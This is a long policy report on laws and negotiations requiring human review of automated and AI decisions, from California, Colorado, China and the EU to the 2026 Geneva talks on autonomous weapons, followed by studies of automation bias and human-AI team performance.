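The federal government places stricter demands on itself than on banks. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train the people who operate them. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal to a human. If a federal agency used a model to reject applications for its own loans, the memorandum would probably apply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive the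 requirements, and the memorandum gives applicants no right to sue.

California has a much firmer rule for health insurance. Its law SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. The tool can still approve care alone, so the law requires a human for the decisions most likely to hurt a patient. The same rule in banking would let software grant loans but require an employee to decide every refusal.

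Such a rule can fail if the reviewer spends too little time on each case, as with the British two-second glance. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed rejections of more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

#### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required impact assessments and imposed duties to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. The state first postponed it from February to June 2026, and then the attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

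Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, including lending decisions. This test is broader than the "solely automated" test in Article 22 of the GDPR because it can cover a loan refusal by an employee who read an automated score first.

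Under the law, a refused applicant will be able to correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, points out that many industries are exempt, so the applicant would first have to find out whether the lender is covered. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant can't sue a lender that ignores it.

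Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to wider concern about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's own delay as signs of that concern. The 2024 law was replaced before it applied to anyone, so there was no experience of it working badly.

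### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. Its definition of automated decision-making includes using software to evaluate a person's credit status and make a decision. Under Article 24, an organisation that uses such software must ensure that the decisions are transparent and the results are fair. It may not give people unreasonably different prices or other terms. This rule is aimed partly at online platforms that charged loyal customers more than new ones.

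If an automated decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. A refused loan would probably qualify, though the bank could argue that nobody has a right to a loan. Article 24 doesn't specify what happens next. It is most naturally read as requiring an employee to decide the application again, but it sets no deadline and gives the reviewer no particular powers. If the bank rejects the applicant's request, the applicant can sue.

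China's 2020 interim rules on banks' online lending also require some human review, but they are mainly about credit risk. They call for manual checks as a necessary supplement to automatic approval and let each bank decide what triggers a check. A bank could therefore assign its reviewers to large or suspicious loans it is about to grant and have none look at refusals. The applicant's protection against a wrongful refusal comes from Article 24.

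If the applicant does sue, a human judge must decide the case. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court said in an opinion on AI in the courts that AI may not replace judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use its results only for reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. They can also stop using an AI tool at any time. This is partly because a court exercises the power of the state, and a particular official must answer for how it does so.

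Other Chinese rules put more emphasis on social order. The 2022 regulations on recommendation algorithms, for example, list national security, the public interest and "core socialist values" among their purposes, alongside the rights of citizens. This gives the government a reason to control companies' algorithms even when no individual has complained. Still, on paper, Article 24 gives the refused applicant more protection than US federal law does.

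In practice, judges may have less room for their own judgement than the court's opinion suggests. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Under that rule judges remain formally responsible, but agreeing with the system takes less work than disagreeing. The opinion, issued five months later, says judges may stop using AI tools, which would be an improvement if courts follow it.

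The 2021 law also applies to government bodies, but less strictly than to banks. Government bodies need not notify people about the use of their data when notice would impede official duties, and people can't refuse an automated decision if they don't know that a machine made it.

### What the civilian laws leave out

A refused applicant's rights depend heavily on where legislators drew the law's boundaries. In the EU, Article 14 will cover a model that refuses someone as a poor credit risk but not one that refuses the same person as a suspected fraudster, because there is an exception for fraud detection. A mistaken suspicion of fraud may do more harm than a mistaken credit score, since it can follow someone from bank to bank. Legislators made the exception to avoid hindering the fight against fraud, not because fraud models make fewer mistakes.

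The AI Act's largest gap is defence. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company uses them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. The member states' governments widened the exclusion in their December 2022 negotiating position, and most of their wording remained in the final Act. The 2026 amendments changed other parts of the Act's scope but not this exclusion.

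In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened for signature an AI convention that states outside Europe can also join. Britain has signed it but had not ratified it by October 2026, according to Rijo. The convention requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence entirely and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, provided that they respect international law. The US memorandum on high-impact AI likewise excludes national security systems.

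There are legal reasons for these exclusions. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's statute has kept defence outside its remit since 1949. Soldiers also work under the law of war, which was designed for situations where killing can be lawful, so a rule written for banks would fit their work badly.

But those reasons concern who has authority and which body of law should govern. They don't depend on evidence that military systems make fewer errors or that officers resist automation bias better than bank employees do. From December 2027, a football stadium that uses a new face-recognition system to spot banned fans will need two trained people to confirm a match before staff turn anyone away. An army could use the same software to identify someone for a missile strike, and the AI Act would not require anyone to confirm the match.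 The law of war would still require the army to check its targets, but it doesn't specify how many people must do so.

The exclusion does not cover civilian uses of a product that also has military uses. If the company sells its software to both the army and the stadium, the civilian version has to meet the Act's requirements. The army might get the same controls, because maintaining two versions costs more. But the company is not obliged to keep them in the military version, and an army in a hurry may ask it to remove them.

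One reason the AI Act's preamble gives for the exclusion is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force. States are still arguing in Geneva about whether that law is enough.

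## How states negotiated the words "human control" in 2026

For three years the expert group in Geneva worked on a single document, which delegates called the rolling text because its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising it. In December 2025 it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" of autonomous weapons. The version that the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 calls for "control and human judgement". Delegations argued about this change into the final week, partly because it could affect whether anyone must be able to stop an attack after the weapon is launched.

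### The December 2025 draft

The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional because delegations would not finalize any part until they had agreed on the whole. Its definition of LAWS could include a weapon even if a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. A drone that an officer sent to attack any tank in a valley could therefore have counted.

Several of the draft's prohibitions repeated existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Another barred the use of a LAWS if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. The draft also prohibited states from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures.

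The paragraph on human judgement and control came with a list of measures that states "should" take:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- make sure that the system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention;
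- make sure that the weapon can be switched off in time, or that it destroys or deactivates itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Under these measures, the officer might allow the drone to attack only tanks, only in the valley, for one hour and at most four times. After the fourth attack, the drone would need new permission. The draft set no numerical limits, so a less careful officer could have allowed forty attacks over a week.

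Even this draft didn't require continuous control. A drone with no radio link could have met the fourth measure by destroying itself when the hour was up, even though nobody could have recalled it before then. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control before the system selects a target. The group had not settled that question when its final session began.

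### Moving the word "human"

In den Bosch circulated new wording on 11 August 2026 and held three rounds of informal consultations on it before the session opened on 31 August, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The UN produces these transcripts with speech-recognition software, so some words may be wrong, and it doesn't treat them as official records.

The key paragraph now had two sentences. Under the first, states need control and human judgement to comply with the law. Under the second, humans exercise this control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon will be lawful.

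Israel welcomed the new order of words. Its delegate said that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggested ongoing human control over a weapon while it operates (UN transcript of the debate, United Nations, 2026). The delegate accepted that other readings were possible. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it.

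The change affects which nouns "human" describes. Most readers will apply it to both nouns in "human judgement and control", but in "control and human judgement" it applies only to "judgement", which leaves open who or what does the controlling. Pakistan objected that this invites readers to think a machine could control itself. Its delegate argued that control is as human as judgement because people draw the boundary of the area, limit the duration and choose the target profile.

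Britain preferred the new order for almost the same reason that Pakistan disliked it. States control their armed forces and equipment in many ways, and the British delegate described human mechanisms as only one part of a broader set of controls. If the drone's software prevents it from leaving the valley, nobody exercises that control during the flight, though an engineer wrote the software and an officer drew the boundary. Britain could call the boundary a control on the system, while Pakistan could call it something people did. They would agree about how the drone works, so much of this disagreement is about vocabulary.

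The ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A rule based on effects can be looser or stricter than one based on control of the weapon. An officer who has checked that a valley is empty and limited a drone's search to ten minutes may control the effects without any link to the drone. Another officer may control the drone through a live link and a stop button, but not control its effects on a family sheltering out of view beside a tank.

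Other delegations worried more about the word "indirectly". Bangladesh did not want human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria wanted to rule out control that was only nominal. Panama argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible if a weapon's operation leads to a war crime.

Greece, Canada and Panama preferred the old order but said they could accept the new one. Greece could accept it because the second sentence made clear that humans exercise the control, while Canada insisted on keeping the part about what people must determine. Norway was sceptical of the new order because it regarded the old phrase as already a major concession. It would consider the change only if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance of human control. Changing the order would therefore lose little if the other sentences stayed intact, and delegations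 discussed those sentences next.

### Whether judging beforehand is enough

Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to imply constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats can arrive within seconds and a human probably could not intervene meaningfully.

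Norway denied that the proposal required constant control. It read the proposal to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. Its delegate cited the duty of constant care in Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a duty that can require a new assessment when circumstances change.

Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring constant control, and "throughout" was a poor choice of word because the proposal wasn't meant to require that. But the example has little bearing on longer attacks. A ship's gun engages a missile for a few seconds, and the crew can learn hardly anything new in that time. If a drone searches a valley for an hour, a family could arrive after thirty minutes. Under Norway's reading, an officer would need some way to call the drone off, or would have to choose a search short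 enough that the attack probably wouldn't need reassessing.

Pakistan thought the chair's version required too little of states. Its delegate read the words "provided they determine" as suggesting that a state could satisfy the whole paragraph by predicting in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no means of constraining the weapon. The United States had proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but asked what "giving effect" would involve. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If "giving effect" meant only acting with care, a diligent commander would have met the standard whatever the weapon could or couldn't do.

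Israel objected to the same clause for the opposite reason. It feared the clause would require a human determination for each use of a weapon, which it said the law of war does not require. It wanted the paragraph to specify only the result, that the weapon's use complies with the law, and not how people reach it.

The difficulty with Israel's proposal is that some of the law concerns expectations. As Britain pointed out, Article 57 requires judgements about an attack's expected effects and anticipated military advantage. Checking only the result would not show whether the attacker complied, because a lawful attack can unexpectedly kill civilians and an unlawful one can spare them by luck. Israel can answer that a planner may form the expectation once for many attacks, but that again raises the question of how long a judgement stays valid.

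That question is partly technical. Researchers could measure how quickly civilians move into different kinds of areas, and how often an assessment is wrong an hour later. But governments would still have to decide what error rate is high enough to require someone to check again.

### A minimum or a menu

Delegations also disagreed about whether states had to apply all the measures. Israel wanted states to apply them "where appropriate", as practical tools for complying with the law, and said that South Korea and the United States saw them in much the same way. Canada also said they were not cumulative obligations. The ICRC replied that all the measures were necessary, even if the details varied. It argued that they were already very general and set no maximum area or duration, so making them optional as well would leave them meaningless.

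The ICRC also pointed out that two of the measures required only that users "can" do certain things, such as limit the weapon's operation, not that they do them every time. An army would have to be able to set a limit on the drone, but an officer could decide that a particular attack didn't need one.

In den Bosch's opening line for the list was ambiguous about whether states had to follow it, so governments that disagreed on this could accept the same line. Norway called it "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted an obligation but preferred the ambiguous line to an explicitly optional one.

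The chair had also suggested dropping the limit on the number of engagements, which some delegations considered redundant because the text already mentioned the scale of an operation. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked to restore it. Norway argued that a drone's behaviour is less likely to drift from what the commander intended if it needs new authorisation after a set number of attacks.

### What the group cut in the last two days

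On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might make existing obligations look optional (United Nations, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward.

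According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Norway told the group that afternoon that it had found a "razor-thin landing zone" and that further weakening would make agreement difficult. China said that it too had made concessions and still had unanswered concerns. More cuts followed before the group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, the next evening.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the final report with the June 2026 draft. The table combines the article's findings with the December draft and the chair's account of the result. "Apparently kept" means that the measure was under discussion in September and the article does not list it among the deletions.

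| December 2025 draft | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The law of war applies fully | Kept |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | Kept, with wording that allows for states' different obligations |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Apparently kept |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Reworded as "control and human judgement" |
| People understand the weapon's capabilities and likely effects | Weakened: people can understand its use and likely effects |
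| Limit on the number of engagements | Dropped |
| No use if users can't anticipate and limit the effects | Dropped |
| No making or transferring of weapons that can't be used lawfully | Dropped |
| New review after significant modifications | Dropped |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system | Reportedly dropped |

The last entry is uncertain. Türkiye's delegate was still referring to a paragraph 36D on mission parameters shortly before the final meeting, so the clause must still have been in the text then. Hankyoreh 21 lists it as deleted, and after the adoption France said that the group still needed to discuss such limits. Delegations most likely removed the clause in the last hours, though they may instead have greatly weakened it.

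The deleted ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects is probably the biggest loss for treaty supporters, since it came closest to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Two of its opponents gave incompatible reasons for opposing it. Israel argued that the clause went beyond existing law, which requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available but doesn't make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of using it. The United States argued that the clause duplicated another paragraph, which already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Deleting it satisfied both governments without settling which had described the law correctly. Austria was baffled because the clause had been in the text for a long time and no delegation had objected to it before.

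A version before the December draft had also required a weapon's effects to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. The December draft omitted this requirement, Human Rights Watch asked for its return in January, and it was back in June. On 2 September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators could reconstruct them. By then "explainable" had already been removed from the chair's draft, a change Chile complained about. The final report contains none of the four terms.

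The dispute over predictability was one of the more technical ones of the week, and delegations might have narrowed it with more time. Türkiye argued that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan agreed and said it was asking for less than that. Engineers can test how closely a drone's behaviour matches a forecast in given conditions. Governments would then be arguing about the same measurement, though they would still have to agree on how close the match must be.

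### A broader definition with new gaps

The group weakened only some of the text. Under the adopted report, weapons and other technology "operating together" count as a LAWS if they can find, choose and fatally attack a target without a human operator intervening. Before the adoption, In den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the test is what a system can do, according to the United Nations. Its intended purpose and primary function don't matter, and the group had considered and rejected proposals based on those criteria. A government can't exempt a drone that can kill people by saying it built the drone to destroy empty vehicles.

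The chair also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that planners have picked out. A drone that looks for tanks and chooses which ones to attack is a LAWS, but by implication a drone sent against a particular formation that an officer has identified is not. This resembles the American distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. If the officer orders an attack on "the tanks now in the valley", having seen some of them an hour ago, a lawyer could argue for either classification.

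Still, the characterisation is much broader than China's, which covers only weapons that combine five unusual features, but China joined the consensus. The report allows states to adopt a different understanding later, though.

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, calls the formula a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). One of Sari's concerns is the phrase "operating together". Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) quotes an earlier version, which referred to "functionally integrated" components. Sari reads the earlier wording as covering only parts that a weapon needs to work. For instance, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data.

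The new phrase less clearly excludes the station. The chair assured delegations that the meaning hadn't changed, but Sari doubts this because forces increasingly connect many sensors, computers and launchers in a network. One sensor may find a possible target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so states may be unable to determine in advance what belongs to the weapon. Since the test is capability, a sensor might count as part of the weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to legally review equipment that isn't a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether they intended this.

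The same uncertainty affects the human part of the definition. Whether an analyst who confirms an image somewhere in the network is "operating the system" depends on where the system ends. One government could therefore classify the arrangement as autonomous while another cites the analyst as evidence that it is not.

### The meaning that Türkiye put on record

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye read out the conditions on which it would join the consensus. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing law of war, and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye asked the UN to record and publish the statement.

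The second point caused little controversy, because Norway and Pakistan also denied that they wanted constant control. The first point matters more. Türkiye understood each paragraph of the report that contains the word "must" to reflect only the obligations a state already has, although the word sounds as if it applies to every state. Türkiye has not joined the 1977 protocol, and it added that accepting the paragraphs did not mean recognising them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. On this reading, the same sentence about legal reviews can bind Russia, which is a party to the protocol, more tightly than it binds Türkiye.

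Türkiye also called the agreed elements a solid basis for future work, but insisted that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Within days, Austria told the September preparatory meeting that the same elements were a solid basis and concluded that states should now negotiate a protocol, according to the UN transcript.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus on the group's future work. The dispute in November was mainly about the future work. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had argued that the group's report was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, though it didn't reflect all the progress made. Many of the supporters counted in Automated Decision Research's *Over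 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had accepted the draft elements as a basis for negotiations before the group made its final cuts, so they would now have to negotiate from a weaker text or try to restore what was cut.

Treaty supporters wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Austria had argued in September that another mandate for discussion would not solve the remaining problems, because delegations need a concrete goal before they will compromise. The United States wanted five more years of work on a non-binding instrument, while Russia wanted only further discussion.

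Decisions on procedure as well as substance required consensus, so any state could block them. When the expert group's last session opened in August, Russia accepted the rules of procedure on condition that non-governmental participants did not politicise the work or accuse states. Its delegate warned that if they did, the decision on the rules would no longer hold and the group would have to reconsider it.

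The conference opened on 16 November and ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after overnight negotiations. The parties gave the group two years to draft an instrument, a small advance on the previous mandate, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument". They left the instrument's legal force undecided, so the United States did not have to commit to a treaty and treaty supporters did not have to accept a non-binding code.

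Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces two early descriptions of the result. The broadcaster Swissinfo reported a minimal consensus, while the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the talks, welcomed "a significant step forward". Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Two years of drafting could produce a treaty, but any party that dislikes the draft in 2028 will be able to block it, as it could have in 2026.

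### A common floor or a shared ambiguity

One view is that the September agreement set a real minimum standard. The United States had rejected the phrase "human control" in March, but six months later it joined a consensus that using LAWS lawfully requires both control and human judgement. Russia, China, India and Israel joined too. If a government used a LAWS without anyone first judging whether the attack was lawful, it would contradict a text it had accepted, and critics could cite that text against it. The shared characterisation of LAWS may matter even more, because it makes it harder for a government to avoid the subject by claiming that its own weapons are not LAWS.

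On the other view, states agreed on words that each will interpret in its own way. Suppose the officer in the drone example checks the valley, judges that an attack on any tank found within the hour will be lawful, and launches a drone that nobody can recall. A family arrives half an hour later. Israel could maintain that the officer exercised judgement and indirect control before the launch. Norway could object that the law might require a reassessment after the launch, and that the officer had no way to act on one. The phrase "control and human judgement" fits both positions, and the clauses that might have settled the disagreement were removed or never adopted.

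In the agreement, states seem closest to a common minimum on whether people must exercise judgement at all, and furthest from one on when they must do so and what they must be able to do afterwards. That minimum is low. Hardly any government had openly defended using weapons without human judgement, so few had to change their plans to accept it.

A low minimum can still be useful if later drafts build on it. Norway told the group in September that it would have preferred to develop a common understanding of what "human judgment and control" means and doesn't mean. Delegations could still do this by applying the new phrase to the same few cases, such as a ship's gun, a drone in an empty valley and the same drone near a town, and publishing their answers. If Israel and Norway gave the same answer about the drone near a town, they would agree on what the phrase means in that case as well as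 on its wording.

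## Whether human overseers catch machine errors

Laws and policies that require a person to supervise a machine usually assume that the person will notice its errors. Researchers can test this assumption more directly than most claims in the dispute, by giving people a task and a machine that sometimes gives bad advice, then counting how often they follow the bad advice.

People who oversee a machine can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, which includes following a wrong recommendation and failing to act because no alarm went off. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. A study that measures only one of these tendencies can mislead, because an overseer who never overrules the machine catches no errors and one who always overrules it makes it useless.

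### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision of the US directive, ran an experiment with Kahn for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. Participants then received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

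Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was an estimated 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

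But changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because the advice was right about half the time. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds with no time limit, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart could reasonably trust an algorithm described as extensively tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about whether skilled operators would catch its errors.

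In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first survey. On the easier pictures, which showed enough for participants to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

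The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public did, after AI tools had become much more common.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would have been counted as rejecting the advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The analysis covers 516 trials, which is nearly all of them.

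Experts can do much worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
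|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A hospital presumably wouldn't keep a product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the table doesn't predict how many patients would be harmed in practice. But a more accurate product could make its overseers less vigilant, and its rarer errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

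People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70 per cent did. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. Because that figure is a share of errors rather than of scans, it doesn't show that the clinicians would have done better without the AI.

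### Whether people and AI do better together

An overseer who misses many errors could still be worth having if the person and the machine together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

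They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis*. It covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and uses AI agents to find and read the studies.

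| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly older, non-generative | Generative |
| Evidence | 370 comparisons from 106 experiments | 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helps people, but people and AI working together do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. This held in two almost entirely separate sets of studies. The last figure for 2026 is less certain than the others because it comes from only the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone.

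In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments produced both outcomes with the same interface and equally accurate AI systems. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

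Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review works best on tasks that the reviewer does better than the machine, and these are becoming rarer as AI improves. A government that required review because people once outperformed the software would need to test again, with each new model, whether review still helps.

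These averages are limited evidence about safety because most of the experiments measured ordinary performance, such as accuracy over many similar items. A reviewer who slightly lowered average accuracy but prevented one missile from hitting an airliner would be well worth having, yet the average would show only the lower accuracy. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks researchers chose may not represent how people use AI at work.

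Newer AI has made some older findings out of date. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other trials have since found improvements, and that there are signs of larger ones when physicians had training in AI or a better way of working with it. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from having the AI explain its advice, whereas in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that gave explanations. However, the 2026 comparison was exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. People still tend to follow wrong advice, even from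 better models.

### When the machine outperforms the human

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

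The cases were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes an earlier version of the test, in which a physician or AI started with a short summary and had to ask for anything else, such as a symptom or a test result. A second AI model had the full case file and released each finding only when explicitly asked for it. This is more realistic than giving someone the whole file, because deciding what to ask is a large part of diagnosis.

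It still leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as examining a patient, seeing that he is struggling to breathe, or working out that he has misunderstood the question. The hard cases come from a journal that publishes instructive ones, while many real patients have a minor illness or none. A system that did well on the journal's cases could order too many tests for healthy people.

In an April 2026 *Science* study, an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments that included real cases from a Boston emergency department, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The hospital had already treated those patients, so the model was not responsible for anyone's care.

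Comparing AI alone with doctors alone also doesn't show what happens when a doctor oversees the AI. Suppose the AI diagnoses 100 of the hard cases and gets 83 right. A doctor who can't tell which 17 are wrong overrules it in 20 cases, roughly at random. About 17 of those 20 diagnoses were correct, so even if the doctor gets the other three right, the total falls from 83 to about 69. Review helps only if the doctor can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, which is a different skill from diagnosis.

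The same problem arises with weapons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work worse, as in ship self-defence. The need for speed is a good reason not to require human approval of each shot, but it doesn't show that the gun is better than the crew at deciding when to switch to automatic mode.

### The case against relying on human review

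In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people can't reliably provide the protection any of these policies promise.

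Some evidence comes from governments' use of these systems. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial. They tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so the power to overrule the software let some of them add their own biases.

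Green's second argument is that these policies can do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, partly because they were free to ignore it. The court upheld one defendant's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that if a score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

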